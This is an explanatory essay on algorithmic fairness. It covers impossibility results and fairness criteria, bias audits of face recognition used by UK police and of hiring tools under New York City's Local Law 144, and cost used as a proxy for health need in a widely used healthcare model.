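Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How close they must be depends on the size of the gaps allowed between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners can usually tolerate gaps of a few percentage points. Using a grid of values, they counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that two groups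 could have. Allowing gaps of up to 10 points instead of none raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With gaps of up to 5 points, they found many possible combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

They then looked for fair selections in real data, by searching for a set of people to flag that kept all three measures close across groups. Whether one existed depended on the task and on how many people had to be flagged:

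| Task | Base rates | Share of people flagged for which a fair selection existed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women 20.9%, men 24.2% | Any |
| Mathematics exam, Ukraine | Rural 39.9%, urban 28.1% | 5% to 90% |
| Early-stage diabetes, Bangladesh | Women 90.1%, men 44.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian-language exam, Ukraine | Female 4.3%, male 10.7% | None |

The search used the true outcomes, so it shows that a fair selection exists but not that a trained model would find it. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) come closer to a usable method in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. Their software adjusts a trained model's outputs to satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together as nearly as possible, and they report little loss of performance.

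A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large ratio. Suppose a much better loan model wrongly flags 6% of repayers in group A and 1.5% in group B, with a true positive rate of 60% and a positive predictive value of 91% in both. The groups differ by less than 5 points on every measure, but a creditworthy person in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly denied a loan. Relaxing the criteria therefore weakens the impossibility argument most when the model is accurate and the base rates are close, and whoever sets the tolerance still has to justify it.

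### Is each criterion a requirement of fairness?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of the criteria aren't requirements at all. He imagines giving each person a coin at random and then sending them at random to one of two rooms. Each coin has a label with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm reads the label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden considers this perfectly fair, since it ignores the room and uses the best information there is. He then supposes that the coins fall as follows:

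| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 people at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 people at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorem doesn't explain these differences. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

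Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a model estimates a defendant's risk from what other people did. They think people have some claim to be treated as individuals. Predictions based on other people could violate that claim, so such predictions may have to meet further conditions, such as equal error rates. On this view, Hedden has shown only that not every kind of prediction has to meet the criteria.

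Hedden's paper offers a partial answer by also considering ordinary predictions, such as loan default, for people assigned to rooms at random. Error rates could differ between those rooms too, without the algorithm being unfair to anyone because of their room. But in large groups, random assignment would make the error rates nearly equal, so a large and lasting gap between races needs an explanation other than chance. Hedden accepts that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, which is probably the most useful way to treat unequal error rates.

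Calibration also has critics. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't consider a hiring process biased merely because it is uncalibrated, and that algorithms shouldn't be held to a different standard. Hedden himself describes a case in which calibration requires using group membership. If the coins have no labels, but everyone in one room has a 10% coin and everyone in the other has a 30% coin, only a score based on the room can be calibrated.

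Meeting a list of criteria doesn't establish fairness either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate a criterion that isn't on the list. The proof counts a difference between the groups in the average of almost any quantity as a violation, including differences that nobody would call unfair, so it doesn't show that every model treats someone unfairly.

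### When error rates mislead

Hedden's rooms have different error rates because room B is full of borderline cases. Corbett-Davies and Goel analyse this problem, known as infra-marginality, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They argue that a fair decision rule treats people at the margin alike, so that the least risky person it flags is equally risky in every group. Error rates instead average over everyone, including people far from the threshold.

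Suppose a lender flags 300 people in a group, each with a 60% risk of default, and approves 700 others, each with a 10% risk. It flags about 120 of the 750 people who would repay, a false positive rate of 16%. The lender then advertises to very safe customers in the same group, and 1,000 more people apply, all of whom would repay. The false positive rate falls to 7%, although the lender hasn't changed its decision about any earlier applicant. A lender could advertise this way to appear fairer without making its decisions fairer.

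*Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) notes that practitioners still commonly rely on error rates to detect bias, and that popular software toolkits include them. In a talk abstract posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel instead proposes treating people with similar risks similarly. He warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect, but also that calibration guarantees little. For instance, a score that gives every member of a group the group's average risk is calibrated, but a lender could use it to refuse them all, including the lowest-risk members.

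Comparing people at the margin works only if the risk estimates are good for both groups. When a model has less information about one group, that group's scores cluster near the average and its error rates rise, a problem the developer may be able to fix. A tester who finds unequal error rates should therefore compare the two groups' risk distributions before deciding what the difference means.

### Should modellers take base rates as given?

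A lender deciding on loans today can't change how many applicants would default, but base rates can change over several years. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that the impossibility comes from examining one decision in isolation. Under the approach he calls substantive fairness, reformers should ask which social inequalities produced the different base rates, and whether the decision has to make those inequalities worse.

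Even choosing calibration means taking a position on existing differences between groups. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) observe in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French bank supervisor, that criteria based on predictive values build these differences into decisions and can reinforce them. Demographic parity instead rests on the view that the differences are a product of history that lending shouldn't reproduce. Repayment data can't settle which approach is right.

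An institution can also change what a flag does to people. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who wouldn't reoffend, the average extra penalty for one group is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag meant 12 months in jail instead of none, ProPublica's rates would imply that black defendants who wouldn't reoffend spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than white defendants who wouldn't. If a flag meant one month, the difference would be about a week. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a false positive may do little harm.

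In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) takes this line of thought furthest, arguing that a model's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so critics should examine the organisation that uses the model. This is a good objection to auditing only the model, but the statistics are still useful because Chouldechova's calculation depends on the false positive rates as well as the penalties.

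The impossibility theorem shows that when base rates differ between groups, whoever uses an imperfect model must decide which inequalities to accept. It doesn't show that no model can be fair. Changing the model is only one way to reduce the harm.

### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Developers can change the data before training. One method, reweighing, gives each training case a weight so that group and outcome are no longer related. In the loan example, each defaulter in group A would count as 0.7 cases and each repayer as 1.3, while each defaulter in group B would count as 1.75 cases and each repayer as 0.81. Both groups would then have a weighted default rate of 35%. Other methods correct suspect labels or transform the inputs to remove information about the group. The developer can then train any kind of model on the changed data. But Smola and Smola proved that when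 base rates differ, inputs contain no information about the outcome if their distribution is the same in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome.

During training, a developer can add a penalty for unfairness to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap between groups

The gap might be the difference in false positive rates, and a larger λ puts more weight on reducing it. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's outputs, and training penalises the first model whenever the second predicts correctly. Chhun and colleagues note that these methods may give the best balance of fairness and accuracy because they optimise both at once. But they require access to the training process, which a bank that buys a finished model won't have.

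After training, a user can change the decisions without changing the model, for instance by using the separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed or by reconsidering only the cases close to the threshold, where its predictions are least certain. Changing only the decisions works on a purchased model whose formula is secret. But it usually relies openly on group membership, so it is the approach most likely to cause legal trouble.

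### The cost in accuracy

Demographic parity can make a very accurate model much less accurate. Chhun and colleagues imagine 100 applicants in one group, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 in another, of whom 50 would. A perfect model would approve only those 130 and make no errors. If the bank must instead approve 60 from each group, it refuses 20 good borrowers in the first and lends to 10 bad ones in the second, making 30 errors in 200 decisions. Any other shared approval rate between 50% and 80% gives the same total.

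Real credit models are far from perfect, and many applicants near the threshold have almost the same estimated risk, so approving some of them instead of others costs the lender little. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, preprint, July 2026) tested this on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The disparate-impact ratio is a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by everyone else's, and the four-fifths rule sets a minimum of 0.8.

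| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Neither the logistic regression nor the more accurate network used sensitive attributes as inputs, but both failed the four-fifths rule, the network by a wider margin. Adversarial debiasing raised the selection-rate ratio above 0.8, with an AUC 2.7 points below the network's but still well above the logistic regression's. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points.

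Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. Bell and colleagues cite similar evidence from four public-policy problems, in which another team equalised false negative rates without lowering positive predictive value. These results make it unlikely that fairness usually requires a large loss of accuracy. But Alcarva's data come from one lender, and AUC doesn't measure how much money a lender would lose. Lenders also generally struggle to measure that financial cost, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

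### Who pays for parity

The ratio between two groups' approval rates doesn't show how a lender improved it. If a lender approves 46% of applicants from a disadvantaged group and 80% of everyone else, the ratio is 0.58. The lender can raise it to 0.85 by approving 68% of the disadvantaged group, or by cutting everyone else's approval rate to 54%. Critics call the second route levelling down, because it makes some people worse off and nobody in the disadvantaged group better off.

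Lenders may be especially tempted to level down when they try to meet equalised odds. Without better information about group A, the lender can still equalise the loan model's false positive rates by making worse decisions about group B. It could follow the model for 40% of group B's applicants, flag another 36% at random and approve the remaining 24% at random. Group B's true positive rate would stay at 60%, and its false positive rate would rise from 10% to 40%, the same as group A's. The lender would then refuse 320 of group B's repayers instead of 80, and group A would gain nothing.

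Smola and Smola found the same pattern in data on incomes and COMPAS defendants. They measured how informative a decision rule was by subtracting its false positive rate from its true positive rate. In all 30 of their tests, the best rule with equalised odds was exactly as informative as the best threshold for the group that was harder to predict, so the whole loss fell on the other group.

They also calculated the minimum inequality a useful model must have. They measured inequality as the gap in flag rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. This total must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, in whichever group that difference is larger. For the loan model, the minimum is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, and the actual total is 0.6. The lender could reach 0.15 without making decisions for group B worse, but only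 by predicting defaults equally well in group A. That would take better data on group A, which costs more than flagging people at random. Both remedies would get the same result in an audit that reports only the gap in error rates, so auditors should also report each group's error rates before and after the change.

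## Measuring errors by group in face recognition and hiring

To compare error rates across groups, an auditor has to choose the groups, identify who belongs to each, and collect enough cases from all of them. These choices, and the threshold at which the auditor tests the model, can determine whether the auditor finds a disparity.

### Planning the comparison

Auditors usually start with the groups that discrimination law protects, then narrow the list to those they can measure. In its test of the UK police's face-search software, the National Physical Laboratory compared Asian, Black and White people because they are the largest groups in both the national population and arrest records. These comparisons excluded the 24 of its 401 volunteers who had a mixed or other background. "Asian" included people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi origin, so the average could have hidden a problem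 that affected only one of these groups.

The laboratory's volunteers stated their own ethnicity. Employers and lenders often lack this information, because applicants decline to give it or the company never asked. An auditor can guess from names, addresses or photographs, but wrong guesses tend to hide disparities. Suppose two equally large groups have false positive rates of 40% and 10%, and the auditor misclassifies a random 20% of each group as members of the other. The measured rates will be 34% and 16%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18.

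Smaller gaps between groups take more cases to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 10% and 20%, an auditor needs about 200 real negatives from each group. For rates of 10% and 12%, the auditor needs about 3,800 from each.

Rare errors are even harder to compare between groups. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts from live face recognition cameras in 2024–25, 10 of which were false. Ten false alerts are far too few to show whether the cameras misidentify one ethnic group more often than another.

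Combining attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, can reveal errors that separate comparisons miss, but each added attribute divides the sample into smaller groups. Two sexes, three ethnic groups and four age bands make 24 combinations, which would leave about 16 of the laboratory's volunteers in each. The laboratory combined only sex and ethnicity.

### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

The best-known audit of combined groups is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified each person's skin as darker or lighter using a scale from dermatology. The error rates for two of the three products were as follows:

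| | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% |

There were about 270 photographs of darker-skinned women, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, much less than the gap in error rates between them and lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that newer versions of the systems had cut the error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5% for Microsoft's and 17% for IBM's.

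*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising who they are, though people often cite it as evidence about police face matching. The first large study of demographic differences in face matching was *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8 million people. They used country of birth where they had no record of ethnicity.

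Much of the study concerned one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a traveller presents a passport. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did not have the high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In one-to-many searches, which compare one face with a whole database, some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

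Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the leading developers had changed in NIST's latest results for one-to-one matching, but gaps between demographic groups remained. According to a Federation of American Scientists figure quoted in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the best system available in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

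This ratio compares the error rates of two narrow groups selected from many, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates usually grows as a tester defines more groups. The ratio also doesn't measure how common the errors are. Rates of one in a million and 358 in a million would have the same ratio as rates of 0.1% and 35.8%, but would affect far fewer people.

### The test of the UK police's face search

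The National Physical Laboratory's 401 volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets. Their photographs included custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and selfies. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 "filler" images, which were real custody photographs in roughly equal numbers for each combination of sex and the three ethnic groups. In 3,914 of the searches, the database held no photograph of the volunteer, so any match had to be false.

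The results depend heavily on the face-match threshold:

| Volunteers | Missed at 0.90, when in the database | False match at 0.85, when not in it | False match at 0.80 | False match at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.7% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 2.1% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 17.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |

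At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it missed Black volunteers more often than White or Asian ones. At 0.80, nearly all of the false matches for Black volunteers were for women. An audit that reported results only by ethnicity would have found a false match rate of 5.5% for Black volunteers, without showing that the rate was much higher for women than for men.

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the ratio of the Black to the White false match rate from well over 100 to about 4, but increases the difference between the rates from about 5 percentage points to 39. An auditor who compares ratios could conclude that 0.70 is fairer, although it exposes people in every group to many more false matches.

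Although the gap itself is well established, the figure for White volunteers is also too small to support a precise ratio. If they were photographed about as often as the other volunteers, they account for about 1,600 of the searches. A rate of 0.04% then means about one false match, and a second would have halved the ratio.

Each volunteer appeared in several searches, so the searches aren't independent. The 60 Black women supplied perhaps 590 searches. If these had been independent, the standard error of the women's 9.9% rate would be about 1.2 points. The laboratory reports 2.6 points, which means the searches give only about as much information as 130 independent ones. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

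Testing many groups also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. The laboratory used the conventional 5% significance level, meaning that each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference when there is none. It made 12 main comparisons, six for missed matches and six for false matches. If these were independent and the software treated every group alike, the chance of at least one false finding would be 46%.

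The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.4%. The laboratory decided it didn't need such a correction, partly because stricter levels make it easier to miss real differences. At the 0.4% level, the overall difference in false matches between men and women would no longer be statistically significant, and the difference between age groups would narrowly miss significance. The differences between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men would still be significant.

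### Three ways to count as equitable

The laboratory considers a system equitable if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Performance doesn't vary between groups, for example because there are no false matches at the chosen threshold.
- Performance varies, but the variation isn't statistically significant.
- Performance varies, but in actual use this makes no meaningful difference to the people concerned.

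The condition about statistical significance is easier to meet in a small test. At a threshold of 0.85, the software returned a false match in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none of those for White women or men. The laboratory judged this variation too small to be significant, but it might have found the opposite for the same software with several times as many volunteers. A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require enough volunteers to show that the true gap is smaller.

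Judging whether a difference in error rates matters in use requires knowing whom the errors harm. In a police search, a false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the photograph. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so the mix of people police search for also affects who comes under suspicion.

The laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and White men 4%. When it weighted the searches to match arrest figures, the shares became 9% for Black women and 29% for White men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can affect equitability more than the algorithm's bias does. The bias is still considerable, because Black women accounted for only 1% of those arrests and White men for 69%.

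The software probably performs worse in practice than it did in the test, for two reasons. The test photographs were mostly clear, whereas police often search with frames from security cameras. Police also search a much larger database, which offers more chances of finding a lookalike at any given threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test lists about 19 million searchable custody images in the Police National Database, roughly 100 times as many as in the test.

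### The dispute over the threshold

Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*, told Parliament that the department had seen draft findings by March 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from National Police Chiefs' Council documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

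It is unknown how many useful leads the police lost in the fall from 56% to 14%, because nobody has published how many of the missing matches were correct. On the laboratory's photographs, even a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 would lose only about 7 in every 100 correct matches. So either many of the forces' leads were false, or their photographs were so much worse than the laboratory's that correct matches also scored poorly. Checking a random sample of the lost matches against how the investigations turned out would have helped to establish which explanation was right.

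The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office said that, at the operational setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches for people in the database. Based on the laboratory's results, that implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least a tenth of the searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a false match. The Home Office described this as a higher chance of error for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

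It published the results in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told about the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), speaking for the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, acknowledged in the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design".

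In its defence, the Home Office said that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review every possible match, and that police must look for other evidence before acting. The police reissued their guidance on these checks. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the replacement's tests, the new algorithm can run accurately at settings with no statistically significant demographic variation. The police will still choose which settings to use.

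CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 report. UK police ran 291,341 searches of previously recorded images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If the inspectorate counted matches the same way the police chiefs had, that share is even higher than before the brief change of threshold. The inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks, and that forces didn't always record their searches.

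These findings weaken the Home Office's defence, which depended on human checks to make the software's bias harmless. Missing records also make it hard to find out whether false matches led police to question innocent people, or who those people were. The same month, the Home Office announced plans in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) for legislation and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

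### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or sorts job applicants and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias between groups within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

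The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each of seven racial or ethnic categories, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 30% of White women and 24% of Black women, and no group has a higher rate than White women, the ratio for Black women is 0.8. The auditor may leave out categories with less than 2% of the applicants, and must report how many people had no recorded sex or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, though many people judge the results by the four-fifths rule.

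The audit checks only something close to demographic parity. These figures aren't error rates, and the auditor doesn't need to find out which applicants would have done the job well, so the audit can't distinguish a tool that overlooks good candidates in one group from one that responds to real differences in qualifications. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

For tools that produce a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 46% of that group and 54% of the other score above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it interviews about 4% of the lower-scoring group and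 6% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.66.

An audit can also hide a disparity by pooling different jobs, as in this hypothetical case:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 200 of 800 (25%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse jobs | 80 of 200 (40%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.88 |
| Both | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 310 of 1,000 (31%) | 1.11 |

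Black applicants do worse in both kinds of job but better overall, because most of them applied for the jobs that were easier to get. The lowest impact ratio in the pooled audit would be 0.90, for White applicants. Researchers at Stanford found in 2026 that real hiring tools can pass audits while their results differ by race and by role. An auditor can avoid this by reporting each job separately, although the samples will be smaller.

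Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their software "substantially assists" a decision. An employer with a low impact ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because publishing the ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

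The city relies mostly on complaints to find violations, but job applicants rarely know what software has assessed them. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that the city department received only two complaints in the first two years of enforcement. The department found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline never reached the department.

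## Choosing the target, and how unintended behaviour was understood

An auditor measuring a hiring tool's error rates would need a record of how well people did the job, such as sales figures or a supervisor's ratings, and would have to trust that record. Most tests of accuracy and fairness compare a model's output with a recorded target, so a model that predicts the wrong target well for every group can pass all of these tests.

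Social scientists call the thing someone really wants to know a construct. When nobody can record the construct directly, the target is a proxy for it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, list the construct, target and decision for eight systems, including these five:

| System | Construct | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Rearrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, or what bail to set |
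| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Navigate | Dropping out of school | Varies, for example enrolment until the next autumn | Whether to offer a student help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to give a patient extra care |

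### Four faults that a held-out test misses

A poor proxy is a correctly recorded quantity that differs from the construct. Sales figures, for instance, leave out whether a salesperson is rude to customers or unhelpful to colleagues. A company that hires people based on their predicted sales could lose business in the long run, even if every prediction is right.

Labels are biased when they are wrong more often for some people than for others. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups commit a crime within two years, and the police arrest 60% of offenders in one group and 30% in the other. The arrest rates are then 18% and 9%. A model that predicts arrests correctly will rate the first group as twice as risky, and a held-out test will confirm this because its labels come from the same arrests. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, add that arrest records include false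 arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest. The base rates in the COMPAS dispute are rates of rearrest, so they can't show how much of the gap between Black and White defendants comes from offending and how much from policing.

Labels are selective when outcomes exist only for people whom someone has already chosen. Suppose 1,000 people with no credit history apply for loans. A loan officer interviews them all and approves the 100 who seem most reliable, of whom five default. A model trained on those 100 loans, using only the written records, will predict that people with no credit history default 5% of the time, and it will appear accurate when tested on other approved applicants. If 30% of the 900 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the true rate for all 1,000 is 27.5%. The data are consistent with any default rate among those 900, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.5%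 to 90.5%. FICO's unlabelled consumers posed the same problem. Wang and colleagues point out that Upstart has default data only on people who got loans, and that HireVue, which sells hiring software, trains its models on people whom employers have already hired.

Even a correct prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. One student may have an 80% chance of dropping out because her family is moving to another city, and another a 50% chance because he is failing mathematics. If tutoring would halve his risk and do nothing for hers, a college that tutors the students at highest risk first will waste its tutor's time. A decision based on a prediction can also change the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail makes reoffending more likely, so a judge who sets high bail because of a high risk score may be increasing the chance that the defendant reoffends.

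More labels of the same kind would not correct any of these faults.

### Cost as a proxy for health need

The best-documented example of a poor proxy comes from US healthcare. Health systems run care management programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so commercial models help choose the patients. By industry estimates, these models score about 200 million people a year.

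Outsiders rarely see a commercial model's inputs, target and scores together. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had all three for one widely used product, along with the medical records of the patients it scored. Wang and colleagues identify the product as Optum's ImpactPro. The patients attended a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White.

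The model predicted a patient's total medical costs for a year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The model looked fair when judged against its target, cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so a score corresponded to about the same cost for both groups. A check for demographic parity would also have shown no disadvantage to Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold.

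In the medical records, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. The difference in diabetes severity alone would imply a death rate about 30% higher, according to Obermeyer and colleagues.

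Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts costs correctly will on average score Black patients lower than equally ill White patients, and more accurate cost predictions would not correct this.

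To see how much the disparity mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

It is easy to read 46.5% as the result of choosing a better target, but no model produced it. The simulation never replaced a healthier White patient with a sicker White one, as a model aimed at illness would. For a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data with different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

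| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is the better estimate of a new target's effect. It is still nearly a doubling, and it came with a moderate loss of accuracy in predicting costs.

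Doctors made the final choice for most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen at each score level.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the inputs and training method but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned further improvements for a future version. The 84% reduction was calculated from existing records, so it doesn't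 measure how many more patients got care.

### Construct validity

Psychologists and political scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or ideology. They ask whether a measure has construct validity, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach brought this test to machine learning and divided it into seven aspects. They apply several to the cost model, and the figures from Obermeyer and colleagues supply the rest:

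| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of health need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes. Sicker patients generally cost more. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | No. Cost also depends on access to care. |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other good measures of the construct? | Mostly. Costs and health needs are highly correlated. |
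| Discriminant validity | Are the scores free of the influence of other constructs? | No. They differ by race among equally ill patients. |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related facts that the model leaves out? | Not equally. The same score goes with worse health in Black patients. |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support established findings? | Poorly. The average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients, who had 1.9 and 1.2 chronic conditions. |
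| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? | Healthier White patients get extra care ahead of sicker Black patients. |

Checking the cost model's predictive validity means comparing its scores with something other than costs, such as blood pressure. This differs from a held-out test, which checks whether the model predicts the costs of new patients, which it did.

As evidence against the model, Jacobs and Wallach cite the finding that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. That figure is weak evidence on its own because Black patients were a smaller share of the hospital's sample. The difference in health between Black and white patients with the same score is much stronger evidence.

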